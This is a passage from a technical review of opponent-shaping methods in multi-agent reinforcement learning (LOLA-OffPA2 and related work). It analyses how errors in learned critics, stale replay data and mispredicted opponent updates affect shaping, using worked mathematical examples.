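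LOLA-OffPA2 with exact critics could thus reach cooperation by a different route from the one Bighashdel and colleagues suggest. But the agents would first have to move far enough from the random start, against a gradient that favours defection. This would be unlikely to happen by chance in all five runs.

An experiment could separate these explanations by starting from the idealised case and adding the complications one at a time. The game has a closed form, so the experimenter can calculate the exact critics after every update. The basic version would use those critics, separate parameters for each state and policies that start at one half. Three variants would each change one thing:

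1. Replace the exact critics with learned ones.
2. Replace the separate parameters with a network shared across states.
3. Start from a range of random policies.

If only the learned critics produced cooperation, their errors would be the likely cause. The experimenter should also run LA-OffPA2 and a naive learner in each version, because cooperation that appears without the shaping term cannot be due to shaping. Both payoff tables are worth testing, since at the random start the exact shaping term is zero with the usual payoffs and favours defection with the printed ones. Recording the probability of cooperating in each of the five states would show what the agents had learned. After mutual defection, tit-for-tat defects again and win-stay-lose-shift returns to cooperation, while an unconditional cooperator cooperates in every state.

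### Games where the assumption does no harm

Holding the critic fixed loses nothing in a game that ends after one round, such as the worked example with two levels of effort. It is also harmless in the repeated rotational game, where each agent's policy is a single probability that does not depend on earlier rounds. Changing that probability affects how the agent acts in every later round, and a fixed critic leaves this effect out. But the rounds are all alike, so including the effect would multiply the derivatives by a constant without changing their direction.

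A fixed critic can also capture useful influence in longer games if the agents' actions interact within a step. Suppose two agents choose between the two green landmarks of the particle-coordination game in a single step. The reward is 2 if their choices match and $-20$ if they differ, so the mixed derivative of the reward is $2 + 20 + 20 + 2 = 44$. Each agent's choice strongly affects what the other should do in that step, and the shaping term includes this effect.

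The interaction may appear only in later rewards. For example, if two agents must push a door together to reach a room with a prize, one agent's push makes the other's worthwhile. The critic includes the value of reaching the room under the current policies and omits only the effect of changing how the agents will behave once they are there.

The omission also matters less when the discount factor is small, because credit for later replies carries at least one factor of $\gamma$. This helps little in social dilemmas, where cooperation is worthwhile only if later replies matter.

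It is unclear whether the shaping term contributed to LOLA-OffPA2's high scores in the Exit-Room game, where its results are strongest. The game's basic reward adds separate contributions from each agent's progress towards the right-hand doors, so one agent's progress does not change what the other gains from its own. Any simultaneous influence between the agents would have to come from how their current policies respond to combinations of their positions.

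## Errors in the critic's derivatives and in replayed data

The calculations in the last section assumed exact critics, but the critics in OffPA2 are networks trained on a limited store of old transitions, and the training only fits their values to a target. The shaping term uses only the critics' derivatives, multiplying the slope of agent 1's critic by the mixed derivative of agent 2's critic. Both can be badly wrong even when the values are nearly right.

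### Small errors in value, large errors in slope

In the worked example with two levels of effort, agent 2's payoff is $Q_2 = -\tfrac{1}{2}a_2^2 + a_1 a_2$. Suppose its critic has instead learned

$$\hat Q_2 = Q_2 + 0.01 \sin(10 a_1)\sin(10 a_2).$$

Each differentiation with respect to an action multiplies the maximum error by 10. The critic is therefore wrong by at most 0.01 in value, 0.1 in slope and 1 in the mixed derivative. The true mixed derivative is 1, so the error can double the shaping term or remove it. At $a_1 = 0.3$ and $a_2 = 0$, for example, the shaping term falls from 0.4 to 0.004, and a LOLA agent learns almost exactly like a naive one.

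More training may not help much, because this ripple adds only 0.000025 on average to the critic's squared error. If the observed payoffs vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1, that noise adds 400 times as much.

LA-OffPA2 is less affected by the ripple because it needs only first derivatives. With $\hat\eta = 0.2$, the ripple changes its prediction of agent 2's next action by at most 0.02.

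If agent 2 learns from the same critic, it will follow the ripple in the critic too, so the ripple isn't really an error for a single step. But the ripple shifts as the critic trains, so agent 1 would be adapting to an incentive that soon disappears. To have a lasting influence, agent 1 needs to know how its actions affect agent 2's real payoff.

Methods that use scores are less exposed to errors in the critic's derivatives, because they multiply the critic's value by a score instead of differentiating the critic. *All-Action Policy Gradient Methods* (Petit, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2019) bounds the error of such a gradient for a single agent. One part of the bound is proportional to the critic's mean squared error in value, so small ripples in the critic have little effect. The rest shrinks as the agent samples more actions in each state. OffPA2 differentiates the critic, which avoids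 the noise of scores but makes the method sensitive to the critic's shape.

Petit and colleagues also analysed gradient ascent with a biased gradient. The bias can speed up or slow down learning, depending on its direction. Steady improvement is guaranteed only while the bias is small compared with the true gradient. Near the point where learning settles, the true gradient is close to zero, so even a small bias matters. In the worked example, agent 1's effort settles at 0.4 times the learned mixed derivative of agent 2's critic, so if that derivative is 50% too high everywhere, the final effort is also 50% too high.

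### Training a critic to have the right slope

D'Oro and Jaśkowski (2020), in *How to Learn a Useful Critic?*, studied this problem for a single agent with a deterministic policy. They proved that

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta J - \hat\nabla_\theta J\big\| \le \frac{L_\pi}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_s\Big\|\nabla_a\big(Q(s,a) - \hat Q(s,a)\big)\Big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)}\Big\|,$$

where $\hat\nabla_\theta J$ is the policy gradient computed from the learned critic $\hat Q$, and $L_\pi$ limits how fast the policy's actions change with its parameters. Only the error in the critic's slope appears on the right-hand side. At $\gamma = 0.96$, the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 25.

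They then measured the slope error on Pendulum, a standard task in which the agent swings up a simulated rod. They trained two critics for a fixed, randomly initialised policy and compared the critics' slopes with the true ones, which they obtained by differentiating through the simulator. They report that the critic trained by ordinary temporal-difference learning "completely fails" to predict the slope, while the one trained with their own method steadily improved.

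They were surprised that agents with ordinary critics still learn reasonably good policies. A rough estimate of the slope may be enough to improve an agent's own action. The shaping term is probably more sensitive to errors because it is a product, so a sign error in either factor reverses its sign.

Their method, MAGE, trains the slope directly. The difficulty is that an action affects the next state as well as the immediate reward, so the slope of the critic's target depends on how the environment responds. MAGE therefore learns a model of the environment:

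1. Train an ensemble of eight models on stored transitions to predict the next state.
2. Take a stored state, compute the current policy's action there, and predict the next state.
3. Compute the temporal-difference error $\delta$, the gap between the target and the critic's value, and differentiate it with respect to the action.
4. Adjust the critic to reduce $\|\nabla_a \delta\| + \lambda|\delta|$, with $\lambda = 0.2$.

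The second part of the loss keeps the values accurate. Without it, training tended to get stuck in degenerate solutions.

During the first 100,000 steps, MAGE learned at least as fast as three other methods on every simulated control task tested. One of these methods differed from MAGE only in how it trained the critic, so the comparison isolates the benefit of training the critic's slope. MAGE took about twice as long to train as that method. It also needs a differentiable reward function, although a learned one worked nearly as well as the true one.

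In OffPA2, matching slopes as MAGE does could improve the predicted change $\Delta a_2$ and both slopes of agent 1's critic. It would not necessarily improve the mixed derivative, because MAGE matches slopes only at the action the policy would take, and the mixed derivative describes how agent 2's slope changes as agent 1 moves away from that action. One could match the slope at several values of $a_1$ or differentiate the temporal-difference error a second time, but the second option would require a model with accurate second derivatives.

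More recent work on single agents still tries to improve the critic's derivatives. *First-order Sobolev Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also differentiates the critic's target, with respect to both the state and the action, and assumes that the environment is deterministic and differentiable. *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) drops the assumption of determinism by training a critic to model the whole distribution of returns and of their gradients.

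*Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) studies rewards that change in jumps. In a small test environment with such rewards, an ordinary critic's values varied irregularly across actions, and its derivatives were noisy. Some of OffPA2's test games have similar rewards. In the particle-coordination game, for example, the reward jumps when an agent's nearest landmark changes.

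The proposed remedy is to smooth with Gaussian noise, and a short calculation shows why smoothing could help with shaping. Average $\hat Q_2$ over independent Gaussian noise in both actions, with standard deviation $\sigma = 0.2$. The largest error in the mixed derivative falls from 1 to about 0.02, while the true mixed derivative stays at 1. The smoothed derivative can also be computed from values alone:

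$$\nabla_{a_1}\nabla_{a_2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat Q_2(a_1 + \sigma z_1,\, a_2 + \sigma z_2)\big] = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[z_1 z_2\, \hat Q_2(a_1 + \sigma z_1,\, a_2 + \sigma z_2)\big],$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent standard Gaussian variables. If the critic's value is never off by more than 0.01, this derivative is off by at most 0.16, whatever the shape of the error. The drawbacks are some sampling noise and the loss of any real interaction that takes place on a scale much smaller than $\sigma$.

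### Critics that cannot represent the interaction

Some critics have no useful mixed derivative because of their architecture. ReLU, the most common activation function in neural networks, returns $\max(0, x)$, so a network of ReLU units is piecewise linear. Within each piece the slope is constant and every second derivative is zero, and an agent's actions almost never land exactly on a boundary between pieces.

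A ReLU critic with many small linear pieces can approximate $a_1 a_2$ arbitrarily closely and still have a mixed derivative of zero almost everywhere. With such critics, the shaping term vanishes, so the code for LOLA-OffPA2 would compute the same update as LA-OffPA2 without raising an error. The look-ahead term can partly survive, because $a_2$ and $a_2 + \Delta a_2$ may lie on pieces with different slopes.

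Bighashdel and colleagues avoid this by using SiLU, which returns $x/(1+e^{-x})$. It looks like a rounded ReLU and has derivatives of every order, so the mixed derivative exists, but it may still be inaccurate. If a network's weights scale the input of a SiLU unit by 20 and its output by 1/20, the unit is almost a ReLU. Its second derivative reaches 10 at the bend and is close to zero elsewhere. A smooth critic can therefore still have a mixed derivative that is negligible for most actions and very large in narrow bands.

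The way a critic combines the agents' actions matters too. In team games, many methods factor the critic into one part for each agent, which makes learning easier when there are many agents. The simplest version adds the parts together:

$$Q(s, a_1, a_2) = U_1(s, a_1) + U_2(s, a_2).$$

If a critic adds up a separate term for each agent, its mixed derivative is always zero, so no agent could shape another with it. Peng and colleagues use a more flexible version in *FACMAC*, where the combined value can be any increasing function of these terms. The mixed derivative can then be nonzero, but one agent's action can never reverse the other's preference, because the critic's slope in $a_2$ is a non-negative number times the slope of agent 2's term $U_2$, which doesn't depend on $a_1$. Such a critic cannot represent a game in which an agent's best choice is to match the other agent's action.

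In Peng and colleagues' game with a narrow diagonal path, the version restricted to increasing functions got stuck, while the unrestricted version found the best solution. But the unrestricted version did worse on the harder maps of StarCraft, a strategy video game. OffPA2's critics are unfactored, like MADDPG's, so they can represent any interaction, but they may be hard to train with more than a few agents. When Peng and colleagues increased the number of agents in predator-prey to six and nine, MADDPG agents mostly chased each other instead of the prey.

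### Discrete actions

For games with discrete choices, OffPA2's policies output the weights of the Gumbel-softmax function. If the policy gives option $i$ the score $\ell_i$, its weight is

$$x_i = \frac{\exp\big((\ell_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\ell_j + g_j)/\tau\big)},$$

where the $g_i$ are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the Gumbel distribution, and $\tau$ is a temperature. At a low temperature, nearly all the weight falls on one option, and the chance that it falls on option $i$ is the usual softmax probability. The random draws do not depend on the policy's parameters, so software can differentiate the weights with respect to the scores.

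The critic then has to give sensible values to mixtures such as 70% cooperation and 30% defection, which nobody can play in a single round. If the buffer holds the actual choices, the prisoner's dilemma supplies only four pairs of actions in each state, at the corners of a square. With $a_i$ as the weight on cooperation, consider adding

$$c\,a_1(1-a_1)\,a_2(1-a_2)$$

to the critic. This is zero at all four corners, so it leaves the fit to the data unchanged. Yet at each corner it changes the mixed derivative by $c$ or $-c$. An unlimited supply of data would not fix $c$, and the result depends on how the network happens to fill in the square.

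Peng and colleagues use a "straight-through" variant, which passes the real choice to the critic and uses the softened weights only when differentiating. The critic is then evaluated where it has data, but its slopes still depend on its values between the corners. With OffPA2, the predicted change would also move the opponent's weights off the corner, possibly below 0 or above 1.

When each agent has few actions, a simple alternative is to average the critic over real pairs of actions, as in the exact calculations for the prisoner's dilemma. The mixed derivative then combines only four of the critic's values, so if each is accurate to within 0.01, the mixed derivative is accurate to within 0.04. Averaging takes four critic evaluations per state in the prisoner's dilemma and 25 in the particle-coordination game, where each agent has five actions. The number of evaluations grows exponentially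 with the number of agents.

### Overestimation

Learned critics also tend to overestimate values. A policy moves towards actions with high estimated values, and some of those estimates are high only because of errors. The critic's targets use the same policy's actions, so the errors spread to earlier states. Suppose two actions are equally good and the critic's estimates have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The higher estimate is then 0.056 too high on average. If this happens at every step with $\gamma = 0.96$, the overestimate can build up to 1.4.

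The usual remedy for overestimation is to train two critics and use the lower of their estimates in the target. TD3, an extension of DDPG, does this, and D'Oro and Jaśkowski built MAGE on TD3. OffPA2's published algorithm has one critic per agent and no such correction.

Critic errors can harm shaping when they vary with the actions. An overestimate that is the same for all actions is harmless because its derivatives are zero. A LOLA-OffPA2 agent looks for actions that seem to draw a favourable response from its opponent, so it can exploit errors in two critics at once.

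The best correction for agent 1's own critic may not suit its copy of agent 2's critic. Agent 1's own critic should estimate its true payoff, but the copy is used to predict agent 2's next learning step, so it should match the critic agent 2 actually learns from, including its errors. If agent 2's critic is overoptimistic, correcting the copy's overestimates would make agent 1's predictions of that step worse.

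### What the stored actions can reveal

Even a perfect training procedure can only learn interactions that appear in the data. Suppose the two agents made the same effort in every stored transition of the worked example, so $a_1 = a_2$. The functions $a_1 a_2$ and $a_1^2$ then fit the data equally well, but their mixed derivatives are 1 and 0, respectively.

Matching slopes, as MAGE does, would not help here. Adding $\tfrac{1}{2}(a_1 - a_2)^2$ to agent 2's payoff gives

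$$-\tfrac{1}{2}a_2^2 + a_1 a_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(a_1 - a_2)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}a_1^2.$$

Wherever $a_1 = a_2$, this function has the same value as the true payoff and the same slope with respect to each action. But its mixed derivative is zero, so a LOLA agent using it would have no shaping term.

This pattern is likely to arise in practice. In the worked example, a naive agent 2 moves towards whatever effort agent 1 makes, and the two settle at equal efforts. In larger games, both agents respond to the same state, so two deterministic policies without exploration produce only one pair of actions in each state. Old transitions add some variety because they come from earlier policies, but if the agents changed together, their old actions also lie along the same line.

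Exploration noise supplies the missing variation, provided that it is independent for each agent. Small noise is much less informative about the mixed derivative than about a slope. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the critic's targets have standard deviation $\nu$, the standard errors after $n$ transitions near one state are roughly

$$\frac{\nu}{\sigma\sqrt{n}}\ \text{ for a slope} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\nu}{\sigma^2\sqrt{n}}\ \text{ for the mixed derivative}.$$

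With $\nu = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, estimating a slope with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 10,000 transitions, and estimating the mixed derivative to the same precision takes about a million. Halving $\sigma$ multiplies the first number by 4 and the second by 16. A network needs fewer transitions per state because it also learns from similar states, but the mixed derivative is still harder to estimate.

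Bighashdel and colleagues define their behaviour policy with standard Gaussian noise, so $\sigma = 1$. With this much noise, about 100 transitions would suffice for either estimate. But in a game where actions range from 0 to 1, the noise would push an intended action of 0.5 outside the range 62% of the time. It would also take the agents to states that their policies rarely reach without noise.

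### Opponents that have changed

Replay is also difficult in games because opponents change their policies after the transitions are stored. Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem in agents whose critics see only the agent's own actions. They tested two alternatives to the earlier remedies, which were to keep only recent data or to give up replay.

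The first is to weight each stored transition by

$$\frac{\text{probability of the other agents' actions under their current policies}}{\text{probability when the transition was stored}}.$$

If a teammate used to take an action half the time and now takes it 5% of the time, a transition with that action gets a weight of 0.1. This weighting automatically reduces the influence of obsolete data. Because the weights can become extreme, Foerster and colleagues clipped them to between 0.01 and 2, which introduces some bias.

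The second remedy is a fingerprint, a short extra input such as the episode number that identifies when in training a transition was stored. The critic can then learn different values for different versions of the other agents instead of one average.

They tested both remedies in StarCraft battles between small groups of soldiers, with a separate agent controlling each soldier on a team. In three-against-three battles, a recurrent network with 128 units reached a return of about 14 with ordinary replay. It apparently inferred the stage of training from its teammates' behaviour. When they trained it on stretches of only 10 steps, which contained less of that behaviour, the return fell below 10, and both remedies recovered part of the loss. A network with only 16 units did poorly with ordinary replay even on full episodes, and weighting helped it more than fingerprints did. Old data therefore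 do the most harm when a critic cannot infer their age or has too little capacity to use that information.

Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, relied on similar inference in simulated two-against-two football. They drew the four players for each match from a population of 32, and a recurrent critic had to work out who was playing from the players' behaviour. When a weak agent inherited a stronger one's network, it stopped learning until its replay buffer had refilled with fresh data.

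The critics in MADDPG and OffPA2 take both agents' actions as inputs, so old data are still accurate about the immediate reward and the next state. But the value of later rounds depends on the opponent's current policy, and at $\gamma = 0.96$ those rounds carry 96% of the total weight in a long game. Each time the opponent learns, the critic has to relearn this value from new targets. Until it does, its derivatives reflect the opponent's earlier policy.

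The joint-action critic also depends on having the full state. If the opponent remembers three rounds and the critic's input covers only one, the same input can lead to different outcomes. The critic also cannot recover the values of action pairs that nobody tried.

### Stored or recomputed actions

Old actions can also affect the policy updates. MADDPG uses the other agents' stored actions in these updates, while *FACMAC* and OffPA2 recompute them. In a team, adapting to a partner's stored actions favours safe choices over ones that need coordination, a failure known as relative overgeneralisation.

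Besides recomputing the actions, the centralised policy gradient of Peng and colleagues differentiates the team's critic with respect to all of them at once:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\nabla_\theta \mu\; \nabla_{\mu} Q\big(s, \mu_1(s), \ldots, \mu_n(s)\big)\right],$$

where $\mu$ stands for the agents' policies together. They argue that both changes matter. At the start of the narrow diagonal path, an agent that considers moving alone finds no improvement, whereas moving together pays.

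With a differentiable critic, however, differentiating with respect to all the actions at once adds no information. The gradient with respect to a joint action is the list of slopes in each agent's own action, and the slope along the diagonal is their sum. If every agent's slope is zero, so is the joint gradient. The agents in *FACMAC* share one policy network, but separate updates would add up in that network in the same way. The benefit of the centralised gradient therefore probably comes from recomputing the actions, so OffPA2 should benefit too.

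The centralised gradient made no difference with two agents controlling a simulated swimmer, but it helped considerably with ten when the critic was factored. Stale actions could explain this, since a stored joint action with ten components has more that can be out of date. On one of the harder StarCraft maps, MADDPG learned nothing useful with either gradient, so recomputing the actions does not make up for a poor critic.

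### How much old data matters

Evidence from single agents suggests that the effect of old data depends strongly on how an algorithm uses it. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Shared Experience Replay* (Schmitt, Hessel and Simonyan, 2019) studies V-trace, which corrects for old data with clipped probability ratios. It proves that the clipping can lead to a wrong policy even if the agent starts with perfect values. In a set of 3D tasks, performance dropped sharply when all the training data came from replay, but learning was stable when one transition in eight was fresh. Simply sharing stored data between different agents did worse than using no replay.

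OffPA2 does not use such ratios, so it avoids this bias. Including a fixed share of fresh transitions in its minibatches would still be an easy way to give more weight to the states the agents visit now.

*Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results from about 27,000 runs comparing ways of training critics on 14 single-agent tasks. Targets that follow a stored sequence for several steps are biased, unlike OffPA2's one-step targets, and the bias depends on the age of the sequence. Kleuker and colleagues used such sequences without correction and still got better results, most clearly in continuous control. Looking further ahead did not help in itself, so the gain seems to have come from reusing data.

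The same may not hold for games, because a stored sequence also contains the opponent's old replies, and a shaping agent needs to know how its opponent replies now. If the opponent has switched from always defecting to tit-for-tat, the older sequences still show cooperation going unrewarded.

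## How the predicted action change differs from the real one

Even an exact critic and fresh data would give agent 1 only the slope of agent 2's return with respect to agent 2's own action. Predicting agent 2's next action also requires knowing how agent 2 turns that slope into a new policy. OffPA2 predicts the change in action by multiplying the slope by a constant, $\hat\eta$. But agent 2 adjusts thousands of network weights to suit many states at once, so its action in any one state can change by a different amount than predicted, or even in a different direction.

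### Small steps and curved policies

Theorem 1 treats agent 2's action as a linear function of its parameters. In their Theorem 2, Bighashdel and colleagues defend this for small steps by adding the next term of the Taylor expansion. A parameter step of size $\eta$ then changes agent 2's action by $(\eta C_1 + \eta^2 C_2)\,\nabla_{a_2}Q_2$, where

$$C_1 = \|\nabla_{\theta_2}\mu_{\theta_2}(s)\|^2, \qquad C_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\nabla_{\theta_2}\mu_{\theta_2})^{\top} H\, (\nabla_{\theta_2}\mu_{\theta_2})\,\nabla_{a_2}Q_2,$$

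and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the action with respect to the parameters. $C_1$ measures how strongly the action responds to the parameters, and $C_2$ measures how that response changes along the step.

The predicted change is $\hat\eta\,\nabla_{a_2}Q_2$. It matches the effect of some positive parameter step $\eta'$ if

$$\hat\eta = \eta' C_1 + \eta'^2 C_2.$$

When $C_2$ is zero or positive, the equation has a positive solution for every $\hat\eta$. When $C_2$ is negative, the right-hand side rises to a maximum of $C_1^2/(4|C_2|)$ and then falls, so the equation has no solution if $\hat\eta$ exceeds that maximum.

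Suppose $C_1 = 2$ and $C_2 = -5$. The bound on $\hat\eta$ is then $4/20 = 0.2$. A prediction with $\hat\eta = 0.1$ corresponds to a parameter step of about 0.059, whereas the linear rule $\hat\eta/C_1$ gives 0.05. If $\hat\eta$ is above 0.2, no parameter step matches the prediction to second order. The theorem ignores third-order and higher terms, which could move this limit.

When the action is a single number, a small enough $\hat\eta$ thus predicts the right direction of change for an opponent that learns from that state alone. But the matching step can differ from state to state. For the one-parameter policy $\mu_{\theta_2}(s) = \theta_2 s$, $C_2$ is zero, so every $\hat\eta$ satisfies the theorem. With $\hat\eta = 0.2$, the matching step is 0.05 in the state $s = 2$, 0.2 in $s = 1$ and 0.8 in $s = 0.5$. An opponent with a single step size can match the prediction in only one of these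 states.

Agent 1 usually cannot compute the bound, because it depends on agent 2's parameters. The published settings can exceed the bound. In the rotational game, $\hat\eta$ was 0.8 and each policy ends in a sigmoid, which keeps its output between 0 and 1. If both agents take option 1 with probability 0.9, the slope of agent 2's payoff is 0.8 and the predicted change is 0.64. This raises agent 2's predicted probability to 1.54, which no parameter step could produce. If the policy were a single parameter passed through the sigmoid, the bound at this point would be about 0.07. LA-OffPA2 probably did well anyway because the slopes, and therefore the predicted changes, shrink to zero near the equilibrium.

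### Actions with several components

Theorem 2 assumes that a single number converts the slope into a change of action, which is generally true only for one-dimensional actions. If the action has several components, the single number replaces the matrix $JJ^{\top}$, where $J$ is the policy's Jacobian, with a row for each component and a column for each parameter. The diagonal entries of $JJ^{\top}$ give each component's sensitivity to the parameters. The other entries are nonzero when a parameter step that changes one component also changes another, which usually happens when the components share hidden layers.

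Consider two components that respond to the parameters in nearly the same way:

$$JJ^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \nabla_{a_2}Q_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

OffPA2 predicts an action change proportional to $(1, -0.5)$, but the real change is proportional to $(0.55, 0.4)$, so the second component rises instead of falling. Agent 2 has more to gain from raising the first component than from lowering the second, and its network can hardly raise the first without also raising the second.

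If agent 1's payoff increases only with the second component, agent 1 will expect agent 2's next step to hurt it when the step will actually help. The shaping term can also be wrong. Suppose agent 1's action affects agent 2's incentive only in the first component. OffPA2 then calculates no influence on the second component and sets the shaping term to zero, but each unit of added incentive in the first component actually moves the second by $0.9\eta$.

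Games with discrete choices always have this problem, because the weights on the options must add up to one. Suppose agent 2's critic has slope 0.3 in the weight on cooperation, $x_C$, and 1.3 in the weight on defection, $x_D$. OffPA2 predicts that both weights will rise, which is impossible. A real step raises the weight on defection and lowers the weight on cooperation by the same amount. If the buffer holds the agents' actual choices, the data do not determine the two slopes separately. Adding $c\,(x_C + x_D - 1)$ to the critic doesn't change its value at any point in the data, but it adds $c$ to both slopes. With two options, subtracting the average slope from each corrects the direction, giving $(-0.5, +0.5)$ here.

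No constant $\hat\eta$ can be right for every opponent, because two opponents that behave identically can learn differently. Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) showed this with LOLA in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*. They gave two networks the same architecture and different weights that produced the same policy. After one LOLA update with the same settings, their probabilities of cooperation were very different. In another test, they applied a reversible linear transformation to the parameters of memory-one policies. The same policies were still available, but LOLA no longer learned tit-for-tat in any of 20 runs.

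POLA penalises changes in behaviour instead of parameters, and each agent assumes that the other learns in the same way. In POLA's ideal form, agents with equivalent policies make equivalent updates. POLA also works well with a fitted copy of the opponent's policy, since the copy only needs to match the opponent's behaviour. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma where agents remember the whole game, POLA agents with fitted copies cooperated about as reliably as those with the opponent's true parameters. However, POLA usually needs many fresh games for each update.

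OffPA2's prediction has a similar interpretation. The change $\hat\eta\,\nabla_{a_2}Q_2$ is the one that maximises

$$(\nabla_{a_2}Q_2)^{\top}\Delta a_2 - \frac{1}{2\hat\eta}\,\|\Delta a_2\|^2.$$

The predicted action change would be exactly right for an opponent that updated its action separately in each state, maximizing a first-order estimate of the improvement minus a penalty on the squared distance moved. The agents in OffPA2 do not learn this way.

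### Interference between states

OffPA2 predicts how agent 2's action will change in each state as if agent 2 learned from that state alone. But the algorithm averages agent 2's actual update over a minibatch, and a network's weights affect its actions in many states, so learning in one state can change agent 2's action in another.

A linear policy with two parameters shows how this can reverse a prediction. Let agent 2's action be $\theta_2^{\top}\phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ is a vector of features describing the state. A minibatch contains two states:

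| State | Features | Slope of $Q_2$ in agent 2's action | Change predicted from that state alone | Real change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | +1 | $+\eta$ | $-0.3\eta$ |
| Second | (0.8, 0.6) | −2 | $-2\eta$ | $-0.6\eta$ |

The minibatch step is

$$\Delta\theta_2 = \frac{\eta}{2}\Big[1\cdot(1, 0) - 2\cdot(0.8, 0.6)\Big] = \eta\,(-0.3, -0.6).$$

Agent 2 would benefit from a higher action in the first state, but the stronger incentive in the second state lowers both actions. Tuning $\hat\eta$ cannot fix this, because multiplying a prediction by a positive constant doesn't change its sign.

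Agent 1's influence spreads between states in the same way. If agent 1 raises agent 2's incentive in the second state by one unit, agent 2's action in the first state rises by $0.4\eta$. OffPA2's shaping term leaves out this effect.

An agent with access to the other policies can predict the whole parameter step instead. Reddi, Tiboni and colleagues (2025), in *K-Level Policy Gradients for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, do this with stored transitions. One update of their K-MADDPG, at the level they call $k = 2$, works as follows:

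1. Compute every agent's ordinary MADDPG step and apply it to a copy of that agent's policy.
2. Use the copies to recompute the other agents' actions in the sampled states.
3. Update each original policy along its critic's gradient at those actions.

Higher levels repeat the process, always starting from the original parameters. Because the prediction is a real parameter step, it includes the policy's curvature, the full matrix $JJ^{\top}$ and the interference between states, but the critics stay fixed during the calculation.

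On eight StarCraft maps, the FACMAC version of this method had a final win rate at least as high as every baseline's. On two especially hard maps, it was the only method to win more than 5% of battles. Most of the benefit came at $k = 2$, and computing time grew roughly linearly with $k$. These were team games, and Reddi and colleagues did not compare their method with OffPA2, so the value of the more accurate prediction is unknown. Their agents do not differentiate through the predicted steps, so K-MADDPG is a form of look-ahead without shaping. Adding the shaping term would require differentiating each predicted step with respect to the other agents' parameters.

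### Opponents that learn in another way

Both kinds of prediction assume that agent 2 takes one plain gradient step. But in the OffPA2 experiments, agents updated their networks with the Adam optimiser, which divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients. If all of agent 2's rewards doubled, OffPA2's predicted change would double, but Adam's steps would stay almost the same. Agent 1 may therefore overestimate what it gains by strengthening an incentive that agent 2 already follows.

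Adam also reacts slowly. With its usual settings, each new gradient makes up a tenth of the running average. If a gradient has been constant for a long time and then reverses, the average takes seven updates to change sign. For the first six, agent 2 keeps moving in its old direction although OffPA2 predicts the opposite.

Agent 2 may also learn from different data. In the two-state example, a minibatch with only the first state would change agent 2's action there by $+\eta$, and one with only the second would change it by $-1.6\eta$. Agent 1 cannot predict which change will happen unless it knows agent 2's sample. OffPA2 avoids this uncertainty in its own training by giving all agents the same minibatch, but an independent opponent would draw its own and might also train a different critic, with a different slope at the same action.

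Agents that can query each other's policies could measure these discrepancies. After each update, agent 1 would calculate how much agent 2's action changed in a sample of states and compare those changes with the slopes of agent 2's critic. A least-squares fit would give the best constant $\hat\eta$, and a poor fit would show that no constant predicts the changes well. In the two-state example, the best constant is $0.18\eta$, but it still predicts the wrong direction in the first state.

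If agent 2 updates several times before agent 1 does, a one-step prediction is too small, and multiplying it by the number of steps can make it too large. In the game with two levels of effort, each step with $\hat\eta = 0.2$ closes a fifth of the remaining gap between agent 2's effort and agent 1's. Five steps therefore close 67% of the original gap, while the one-step prediction is 20% and five times that is 100%. The shaping term is 1.34 if it accounts for all five steps and 0.4 if it accounts for only one.

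Garcia Segura and colleagues list this focus on immediate effects as one of LOLA's main limitations. M-FOS does not have this limitation and, according to *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), needs no access to the opponent's learning algorithm.

### Opponents that also anticipate

When both agents use LOLA, each wrongly assumes that the other is naive. The obvious correction is higher-order LOLA. Let $h_i^0$ be agent $i$'s naive step. Each higher order responds to the order below it:

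$$h_1^{n+1} = \alpha\,\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + h_2^n), \qquad h_2^{n+1} = \alpha\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2(\theta_1 + h_1^n, \theta_2),$$

where $\alpha$ is both the step size and the prediction length. Order 1 is ordinary LOLA.

In the effort game with $\alpha = 0.2$, the agents can apply the same recursion to their actions. The table shows where they settle if both use the same order.

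| Order | Agent 1's effort | Agent 2's effort | Agent 1's payoff | Agent 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (LOLA) | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.077 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.336 | 0.621 | 0.051 |
| 3 and above | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.589 | 0.051 |

From order 3 onwards, the updates no longer change, and each agent's prediction matches what the other does. The correction helps agent 1 and hurts agent 2, compared with ordinary LOLA.

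An agent does not necessarily gain by reasoning one order further than its opponent. Foerster and colleagues tested this in the iterated prisoner's dilemma with exact gradients. Two LOLA agents earned −1.04 each per round. When one of them switched to second-order LOLA, it earned −1.17 and the other earned −1.14.

The recursion may also fail to converge. In *COLA*, Willi and colleagues give the example of the Tandem game, in which the agents minimise the losses $(x+y)^2 - 2x$ and $(x+y)^2 - 2y$. At $x = y = 0$ with $\alpha = 1$, each agent's update is 2 at order 0, then 6, 14 and 30 at the next three orders, and it keeps growing. Reddi and colleagues proved that their look-ahead recursion, which has no shaping, converges if the learning rate is below $1/(L(n-1))$, where $n$ is the number of agents and $L$ bounds how quickly an agent's gradient changes with the others' parameters.

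Willi and colleagues replace the recursion with a condition that the final updates should satisfy. Two update functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ are consistent if, for all parameters,

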